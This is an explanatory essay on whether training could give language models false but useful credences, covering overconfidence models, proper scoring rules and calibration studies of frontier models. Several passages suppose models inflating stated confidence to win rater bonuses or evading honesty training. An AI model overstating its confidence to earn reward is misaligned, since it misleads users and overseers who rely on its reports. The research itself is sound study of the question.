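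Experiments can separate biased beliefs from biased actions if acting on a false belief loses money. In a computer game that McKay and Efferson discuss, players had to predict whether the next location would contain fruit. They bet on streaks, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. Every strategy earned the same on average, so even a player who knew the sequence was random could have bet on streaks. McKay and Efferson suggest alternating two coins, one biased towards heads and the other towards tails. A player who understood the pattern would bet against streaks, and anyone who kept betting on them would lose money and reveal a false belief.

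### The overconfidence model

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) gives a mathematical model in which false beliefs spread. Two animals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each animal is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other's strength, always by a fixed amount, and may also overestimate or underestimate its own. It claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger.

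Suppose an animal of strength 5 is competing for a resource with a rival that seems to have strength 6. The animal's judgements of rivals are off by 2, so the rival's true strength is 4 or 8, with equal probability. An animal that sees its own strength accurately backs down. One that overrates itself by 2 thinks its strength is 7 and claims the resource. Suppose the resource is worth 6 and each animal loses 2 by fighting. If the rival also claims the resource, the overconfident animal gains 4 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average gain of 1. If the resource were worth only 2, the same animal would lose 1 on average.

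In the simplest version of the model, overconfident animals take over the population when the resource is worth more than one and a half times what an animal loses by fighting. Underconfident animals take over when it is worth less than a third of that loss. Between these values, a mixture of the two is stable, and so is a population of accurate animals if their misjudgements of rivals are small enough. When misjudgements can vary in size, overconfident animals take over if the resource is worth more than about 0.7 times the loss from fighting, and underconfident ones if it is worth less. These results don't depend on bluffing, because rivals can't detect an animal's opinion of itself.

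The result depends on a fixed rule that an animal claims the resource only if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. An animal with an accurate view of itself could instead claim the resource unless its rival seemed more than 2 points stronger. It would then make the same claims as the overconfident animal and earn the same amount. Johnson and Fowler acknowledge that their animals behave as if they were weighing risks. They suggest that overconfidence might be a shortcut that takes less processing or evolved more easily.

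That suggestion supplies the kind of constraint McKay and Efferson ask for, but the constraint is an assumption of the model, so the model can't provide evidence for it. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, also distinguish biased cognition from biased outcomes. They accept that a cognitive bias can be optimal, but think that explanations based on overestimating success in conflicts are inadequate. The model also doesn't meet McKay and Dennett's requirement that a useful misbelief must not be reducible to an action policy.

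### When a false credence would pay

An exam can create the same exception. Suppose a model answers only when its credence is above 0.5, whatever the penalty for errors. With an accurate credence of 0.4, it abstains and scores 0. If training raises the credence to 0.6, the model answers but is still right only 40% of the time. It then gains 0.4 points on average if errors carry no penalty, and loses 1.4 points on average if each error deducts 3. The table compares this model with others that have the same knowledge.

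| Credence | Rule | Average score when errors are free | Average score when an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (accurate) | Answer above c/(1 + c) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 (accurate) | Answer above 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 (false) | Answer above 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 (accurate) | Always answer | 0.4 | −1.4 |

The false credence is useful only because the rule is fixed. A model with an accurate credence and a rule it can adjust does just as well when errors aren't penalized, and better when they are.

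Training could conceivably produce such a rigid rule. Suppose developers first train a model to obey the instruction "Answer only if you are more than 50% sure", and then reward it for right answers without penalising wrong ones. The model could get more reward by inflating its credences while still obeying the instruction, or just as much by ignoring the instruction and keeping its credences accurate. The reward doesn't favour either change, so the outcome would depend on which one training could make more easily.

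We can test for this exception by changing the scoring and seeing whether the model's behaviour adapts. A model that answers freely when errors carry no penalty and becomes suitably cautious when an error carries a 3-point penalty was probably following a flexible policy. A model that doesn't adapt may have a false credence and a rigid rule, or it may answer everything (as in the last row of the table), so failure to adapt is not enough to show that its credence is false.

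Testing a model at many penalties gives more information about its credence than testing it at one. A model that follows the answering rule should stop answering when the penalty reaches p/(1 − p), where p is its credence. This threshold is about 0.67 points for a credence of 0.4, 1.5 points for 0.6 and 19 points for 0.95. If a model is right 40% of the time but keeps answering until the penalty reaches 1.5 points, its credence is probably too high.

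### Two ways to explore

Reinforcement learning has a well-known case in which a false estimate helps. A program that learns by trial and error has to choose between the option that looks best so far and options it has hardly tried. If it always picks the one that looks best, it may never discover a better one.

The method of upper-confidence bounds solves this by adding a bonus to each option's average payoff when the program chooses. In one common version the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. Suppose a program has tried slot machine A 100 times with an average payoff of 0.6, and machine B four times with an average of 0.5. The bonus is about 0.30 for A and 1.52 for B, so B has the higher total and the program tries it next. The bonus makes the choice optimistic but leaves the program's estimate of B's payoff at 0.5.

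The method of optimistic initial values starts a program with estimates that are too high. Suppose machines A and B never pay more than 1, but the program begins with an estimate of 5 for each and always chooses the machine with the higher estimate. It tries A, wins 1, and moves A's estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, to 4.6. B's estimate is still 5, so the program tries B next. Each try pays less than the program estimated and lowers that machine's estimate, which leads the program to explore both machines.

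While it lasts, the estimate of 5 has much in common with a useful false belief. It represents a payoff the machine can't give, it guides the program's choices, and replacing it with the truth at the start could leave the program stuck on the worse machine. But the error shrinks with use, and after 20 tries of a machine, the initial figure makes up only about 12% of the estimate. The false estimate is also useful only to a program whose rule is to choose the highest estimate. If the programmer can change that rule, an exploration bonus can get the program to try both machines without a false estimate.

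Similarly, if a language model solves more hard problems because it overestimates its chances and keeps searching, it would earn just as much reward with an accurate estimate and a policy of searching longer. Penalizing the model for each extra page of reasoning would help tell the two apart, because a model with a flexible policy would search less on hopeless problems, while one with an inflated estimate would keep searching.

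### Changing the payoffs for language models

Several groups have stated payoffs in a prompt and observed whether models adapt. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives the model a multiple-choice question along with the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. The payoffs range from 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 and −1. If a refusal scores 0, a model should answer when its credence is above 0.89 at the first setting and above 0.11 at the last. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the frontier models in this experiment refused more often as penalties grew, but not often enough to maximize their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score, which suggests that their errors came partly from misapplying the rule.

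Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions from three benchmarks, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per error. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

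On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more. A model should then answer only when it is more than 91% confident, but GPT-5-nano's decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied the answering rule to the model's stated confidence, its score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0. The stated confidence could therefore have improved the model's decisions, but the model made little use of it.

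Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not match a model's internal credence. But if credence alone explained why a model answers at a penalty of 100, the model would have to be more than 99% sure of answers that are mostly wrong. A policy of answering everything is a more plausible explanation. Most of the models they tested were small or inexpensive, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

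Moon tested 12 small open models, covering three stages of post-training in four model families. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90% lowered that rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the extra line, models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. A model that abstains often may therefore be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than the stakes.

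In a separate test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they didn't have to rely on their own credence. Moon also gave them the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. They were evidently poor at applying the rule, since a false credence in the answer can't easily explain this score when the prompt supplied the probability.

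Larger models do respond to the threshold. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tried their proposal on four frontier models in 2026, all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than if it had always abstained.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) separates confidence from policy statistically. It fits a curve that predicts abstention from the instructed threshold, the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The curve includes a bias term for how readily the model answers regardless of confidence or difficulty. Moon reports that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, helped cause it. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the instructed threshold was only 10%. Its policy was far more cautious than instructed, unless it gave nearly half its answers less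 than a 10% chance of being correct.

A model's stated confidence may partly reflect its policy for when to answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first answered a question and reported their confidence, then decided whether to pass the answer on to an imaginary user or say they didn't know. Reported confidence was a better predictor of whether the model passed on its answer than of whether the answer was right. A stated 95% might therefore mean roughly that the model is going with that answer.

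All these studies change the payoffs only in the prompt. Models don't collect the points, and their habits come from the rewards in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with one fixed penalty gives a model one attitude to risk, which it can't adapt to users who want a different one. In one study that Moon describes, models trained separately for each penalty did well when penalties were high, but a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. So retraining with new payoffs seems to change behaviour more reliably than stating them in the prompt. But the results of retraining are harder to interpret, because it could change the model's credences as well as its policy.

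### Scores that penalise false credences

If a model always answers, right-or-wrong grading constrains the order of its credences but not their size. Suppose its best guess has a 40% chance of being right and the next best has 30%. The model earns an average reward of 0.4 whether its credence in the best guess is 0.4 or 0.95. It earns less only if its credences are so distorted that it picks a less likely answer.

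A proper scoring rule penalises errors of size too. For a stated confidence q, the Brier score is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, and a lower score is better. If the answer is right with probability p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the average is lowest when q equals p. Log loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its average is also lowest when q equals p, but the loss is much larger for confident errors. For a 40% chance of being right, the averages are as follows.

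| Confidence q | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.82 |

Pretraining uses log loss on each token, so it penalises false credences about the world only where these lead to bad predictions of text.

The Brier score is closely related to the answering rule. Suppose a model states a confidence, and an examiner then draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If t is below the stated confidence, the model's answer counts, earning 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. An answer with probability p of being right gains p − t on average, so one with a 40% chance should count only at thresholds below 0.4. A model that states 0.6 for that answer also has it counted at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, where it loses on average. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally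 Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over all thresholds in this way to derive a reward of one point for correctness minus the Brier score. Tan and colleagues, in their comparison of reward schemes, prove more generally that, apart from fixed offsets, the confidence rewards a model can't game, by their definition, are exactly the ones obtained by averaging over thresholds with some weighting.

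This also explains why the exception needs a fixed payoff. An inflated credence can increase reward at one threshold if the model's decision rule is badly matched to that threshold, but it reduces average reward when the threshold can take any value.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on this combined reward. The model had to reason about the question, answer it, and then state its confidence. They prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states an accurate confidence. If the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

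Log loss does not work in place of the Brier score here. An honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. Rewarding calibration alone creates a similar problem, because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. *CalibraRL* (2026), which also adds a Brier penalty, guards against this by deducting at least one point for every wrong answer, however low the confidence.

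Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. After right-or-wrong training, the model answered 63.0% correctly, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37. With the Brier term added to the reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 with the Brier term. The improvement came mainly from the reward, since asking the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

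The improvement was in stated confidence, which may differ from credence. After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answers scored 0.72 on the same scale, though they were much too high overall. So some information about which answers were doubtful survived the training, but the model's stated confidence didn't reflect it. This fits a false report better than a complete loss of accurate credences.

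The Brier term could still discourage false credences indirectly. If a model states its actual credence, an inflated credence leads to inflated statements, which lower its reward. Training can remove this penalty by correcting the credence or by changing how the model translates credence into words. In the second case, a model with a false credence of 0.6 might learn to state 40%, and it would look well calibrated.

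### Raters who prefer confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models trained to imitate human raters tend to favour high stated confidence. Suppose the reward is one point for correctness, minus the Brier score, plus a bonus of 0.4 times the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states p + 0.2, so a model with an accurate credence of 0.4 should state 0.6. Without the Brier term, the model maximises its expected reward by stating 1, whatever its credence.

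In both cases, as with the grader who rewarded the firm bridge answer, the model can earn the bonus without changing its credence. A false credence would be a disadvantage if it led to worse decisions elsewhere, such as not looking up the date.

Honesty training could change this. Suppose developers have trained a model to state its credence exactly, and raters then reward it for sounding sure. The model can no longer get the higher reward by overstating its credence, but it can if the credence itself rises. Honest reporting would then act as a rigid rule, like "answer above 0.5", and training would reward a false credence. The biologist Robert Trivers similarly explained human self-deception by the advantage liars gain from believing their own lies. None of the experiments above tests whether training can have this effect on a language model. The outcome would again depend on whether it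 is easier for training to change the credence or to weaken the honesty.

Moon's comparison of training stages gives some indirect evidence about preference training. The models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 percentage points higher after training on preferences between answers than after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before. Moon measured this from the probability of the chosen option, so the change was in the models' answer probabilities and not only in how they described their confidence. But the comparison is observational, and the preferences were not necessarily for confident answers. The probabilities may also have become more extreme without losing information. Moon cites an earlier study in which models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. If one such adjustment restores calibration,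 training has probably changed the scale of the model's probabilities but preserved its distinctions between likely and unlikely answers.

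## What calibration measurements find and what they can miss

If training has raised a model's credences above what its knowledge supports, its claims should be true less often than its confidence implies. Researchers can check for this gap easily, because they need only the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right. They often find that models are overconfident on hard questions. But a model can have confident false beliefs without being overconfident on average, and overconfidence can have causes unrelated to any useful belief.

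### Calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of all answers in bin k, pₖ is their average confidence, and qₖ is the share of those in the bin that are right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 22 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

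Expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on where the researchers draw the bins. It also doesn't measure whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning can get a perfect ECE of 0 if it rains on 30% of days.

The Brier score needs no bins. For N answers with confidences pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

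Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25. The score combines calibration with other things, but we can separate them. By the same algebra as for a single answer, the average score in a bin whose answers all have confidence pₖ is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) averages this over the bins, with ȳ for the overall share of right answers, to get

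Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

- **Reliability**, the first sum, is the squared calibration gap. Despite its name, lower is better.
- **Resolution**, the sum after the minus sign, is high when the model is right much more often at some confidence levels than at others.
- **Base uncertainty**, the last term, depends only on how often the model is right. It is also the score the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy.

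For the 100 answers above, the three terms are 0.007, 0.015 and 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.007 − 0.015 + 0.21 = 0.202. The split is exact only if confidence barely varies within each bin, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out.

Many studies also report AUROC, a ranking score equal to the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every confidence doesn't change AUROC, so a badly overconfident model can still rank its answers well.

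### A calibrated model with ten confident errors

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, each with a credence of 0.9, and 90 of them are true. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is 0.09, all of which comes from base uncertainty. The model is perfectly calibrated by these measures, but it holds the ten false claims as firmly as the 90 true ones. If a credence of 0.9 is enough for belief, the model has ten confident false beliefs.

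Any of the ten false beliefs could be useful. For example, the model might believe that the town's bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1934, and believing the wrong date might bring some benefit that believing the right one would not. The calibration figures would be the same whether or not the belief was useful. Good calibration therefore can't rule out a particular false but useful belief. At most, it can count against a general tendency to hold such beliefs.

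The example also shows why we can't recognise overconfidence from wrong answers alone. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models from six laboratories on questions they had to research. In one condition, the models gave 167 wrong answers and stated a confidence of about 80% or more for 120 of them. These figures alone don't show overconfidence, because the perfectly calibrated model in the example above also stated 90% confidence in every wrong answer. The study's better evidence of overconfidence is that models often stated 90 to 100% confidence and were right much less often than that.

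### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, each with a confidence of 0.8. Half are about arithmetic, which graders can check. The other half are about local history, where the graders can't check the facts and prefer firm answers.

| Topic | Claims | Confidence | True | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 80% | 45 (90%) | Underconfident by 10 points |
| Local history | 50 | 80% | 35 (70%) | Overconfident by 10 points |
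| Both together | 100 | 80% | 80 (80%) | None |

The overall ECE is 0 because the two errors cancel out. The Brier score hardly reveals them either, since it is 0.16, compared with 0.15 for a model that correctly stated 90% for arithmetic and 70% for local history.

We should expect this kind of pattern if training rewards overconfidence on only some questions. Researchers therefore have to measure calibration separately on the questions where training rewards overconfidence and on those where it doesn't. To do that, they need to know how graders treated different kinds of questions in training, which outsiders may be unable to find out. They also need enough questions, because a model whose claims about local history were true 80% of the time would still get 35 or fewer right in about 6% of 50-question tests. The two kinds of questions should also be equally hard, since difficulty itself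 has a large effect on calibration.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a similar case, in which a model could be perfectly calibrated overall but too confident about academic citations and not confident enough about state capitals. They propose a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration at every confidence level within each group of questions that researchers list, and these groups may overlap. For example, 80% of the medical claims with a confidence of 0.8 should be true, and the same should hold for legal claims and for claims in Spanish.

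In practice the standard allows some error. For a group g, let P(v | g) be the share of its claims that have confidence v, and let q(v, g) be the share of those claims that are true. The group's average squared gap is

K(g) = Σᵥ P(v | g) × (v − q(v, g))²

The confidence scores are α-approximately multicalibrated if K(g) is at most α/P(g) for every group, where P(g) is the group's share of all claims. For local history, K is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and P(g) is 0.5, so the scores pass only if α is at least 0.005. The test is more lenient for small groups. At the same α, a group with 1% of the claims could have a gap of 70 percentage points and still pass. If overconfidence helps only on a few questions, this test could easily miss it.

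An algorithm can make scores multicalibrated by finding the group and confidence level with the largest error, moving the scores there to the observed frequency, and repeating. This improves the scores a user sees but leaves the model itself unchanged, including any credences it has.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found errors in real data that cancelled out. They studied a separate predictor, calibrated by topic, that estimates whether an answer from Qwen3-8B is right. For computer-security answers that it rated 70–80% likely to be right, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, average confidence was 75.6% and only 50.0% were right, a gap of about 26 points that calibrating by topic had concealed. For the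 remaining answers, average confidence was 76.4% and 90.6% were right.

Calibration can also vary by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found systematic differences between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages. However, multicalibration only ensures calibration within the groups that researchers think to list, and the benchmarks below sort questions by subject, type or difficulty, not by whether overconfidence would have been rewarded in training.

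### From base models to reasoning models

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained base model was reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made its calibration worse. Developers then largely stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation for nine later models, from Llama 3 to GPT-5.5, and found none.

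The GPT-4 finding concerned answer probabilities. Models can also be asked to state their confidence, and neither measure is better calibrated in every setting. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that the stated confidence of post-trained models could be better calibrated than their probabilities, though it was still too high when researchers simply asked for it. In a preregistered study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a slight advantage for stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. But these models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to come next, so its probability is a poor measure of the model's doubts. Answer probability did better in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026),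 with a small reliability error and a resolution close to the best of any method.

Michael and colleagues found that, across all their questions, models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The gap varied widely by task. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and when judging whether a given answer was a fabrication. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all were underconfident.

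To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also had to state the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities come from American life tables. Models stated an average chance of 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true figure was 92.0%.

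People show the same "hard-easy effect", which can arise without any motive to sound sure. If confidence is a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A model that always stated 80% confidence would be overconfident on questions it got right 60% of the time and underconfident on those it got right 95% of the time. If training simply rewarded models for sounding sure, we would expect overconfidence on easy questions too, so the underconfidence there is some evidence that such a reward isn't the whole explanation.

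Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models on the life-expectancy questions. Their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. The models may have seen the life tables in training, so this advantage might not carry over to other tasks.

### Frontier models on ConfidenceBench

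*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest asked about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability, after a prompt explaining that 25% meant a random guess. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

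The last column of the table shows the base uncertainty, calculated from each accuracy. It is the Brier score someone would get by stating that accuracy as their confidence every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
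| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three Brier scores are almost equal but reflect different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score came largely from answering correctly more often than the volunteer, who was better at judging which of their answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence scored no better than a constant 69% would have, and Flash-Lite's scored much worse than a constant 55%.

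Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of questions. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models tended to state 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. Perhaps some answers were easier to guess than intended, and the models took the 25% figure from the prompt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the stated probabilities may partly reflect how models follow instructions.

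These results are evidence against the idea that frontier models are overconfident about everything. Using more computation for reasoning helped somewhat, as GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its low setting to about 0.12 at the two higher ones. But newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was among the most recent and came last.

### Very hard questions and forecasts

Calibration is worse on harder material. Scale Labs asks models for their confidence on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the reliability term, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces figures from February 2026. The error was 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These models answered between 32% and 46% of the questions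 correctly. The error was around 80% for several weaker models.

Errors in the test's answer key may explain some of this gap. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's team partly confirmed this. When the official answer is wrong, a correct answer given with 95% confidence is counted as a confident error.

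Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, avoided the problem of a faulty answer key by using questions that had none. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each one and then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers had the solutions checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, though some proofs assume geometric facts without proving them. They excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or were badly stated in the list.

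The model expected to solve about 54 of the remaining 87 and solved nine.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating 50% throughout. From the table, reliability is about 0.27, resolution 0.01 and base uncertainty 0.09. Nearly all the problem is that the stated probabilities were too high. They still had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher but only five of the other 70.

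The model's overconfidence is real, but the way it chose its problems probably makes it look more overconfident than it would over all open conjectures. If its estimates scatter around the right values, a list of everything it rated above 50% will contain many problems that it happened to overrate. A calibrated model would still have passed, because about 60% of the problems it rated at 60% would have turned out to be solvable, however it had drawn up the list.

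Forecasting gives almost the opposite result. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models, without web search, to estimate probabilities for 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the news. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Giving every question the same probability, based on how often such events happened, would have scored 0.216.

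For Claude Opus, the split on these later events was 0.012 for reliability, 0.034 for resolution and 0.215 for base uncertainty. The model was fairly well calibrated but only weakly separated events that happened from those that didn't. On older events, which its training data could have covered, it separated them better, with a resolution of 0.048. Its reliability worsened to 0.023, meaning its probabilities matched observed frequencies less closely.

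Taking square roots puts the three tests on one scale. The typical gap was about 52 percentage points for the conjectures, 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 11 for Claude Opus on the later forecasts. Difficulty alone can't explain the differences, since the forecasts were hard too. Perhaps people usually write more cautiously about the future than about facts and proofs, and models have learned to do the same. The forecasting result may also depend on which questions were used. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting market.

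### Why stated confidence stays high

Two studies of smaller models examined what keeps stated confidence high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of many mathematics questions from three reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers.

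They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. Training lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. When they moved the trained model to a harder mathematics test, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

They explain this by how reinforcement learning works. A model can only learn from outputs that it actually produces. In their analysis, the force with which training pushes up the probability of stating a value i is

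πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the current probability of stating that value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward overall. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 40% in the remaining case. With the Brier reward, stating 40% is clearly better, but the push towards it is only about 0.003. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

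Wang, Luo and colleagues got around the problem by first fine-tuning models on examples spread evenly across confidence levels. Reinforcement learning then improved both calibration and ranking, with similar accuracy, for all five training methods they tried. In their first experiment, overconfidence persisted even though the reward penalised it, so we can't assume that overconfidence is useful just because it survives training.

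Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B, a small model, stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence ranked answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. The spread of probabilities over the first token of its answer ranked them much better, with an AUROC of 0.701, so those probabilities contained information about likely errors that the stated confidence left out.

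Cacioli tried to train the model to report this information, after publicly registering the plan. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and its target confidence rose with the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the plan, Cacioli kept only questions where the most common answer was right, which removed nearly all the low targets. The model learned to state 95% regardless, and the AUROC fell to 0.509, which was a clear failure by the study's criteria.

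In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the other questions back. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, but stayed at chance when the targets were shuffled. The model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95%, so it ranked its answers well, but its confidence was still 17 to 18 points too low at the bottom and too high at the top. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed its answers as well as its stated confidence. The result comes from one small model and needs replication. The model may also have learned which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, without using any uncertainty about the particular answer.

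### What else could explain overconfidence

Overconfident statements are only partial evidence that a model holds false but useful beliefs. The model's credence would also have to be too high, and the excess would have to bring a benefit. Four other explanations for the overconfidence don't require such beliefs.

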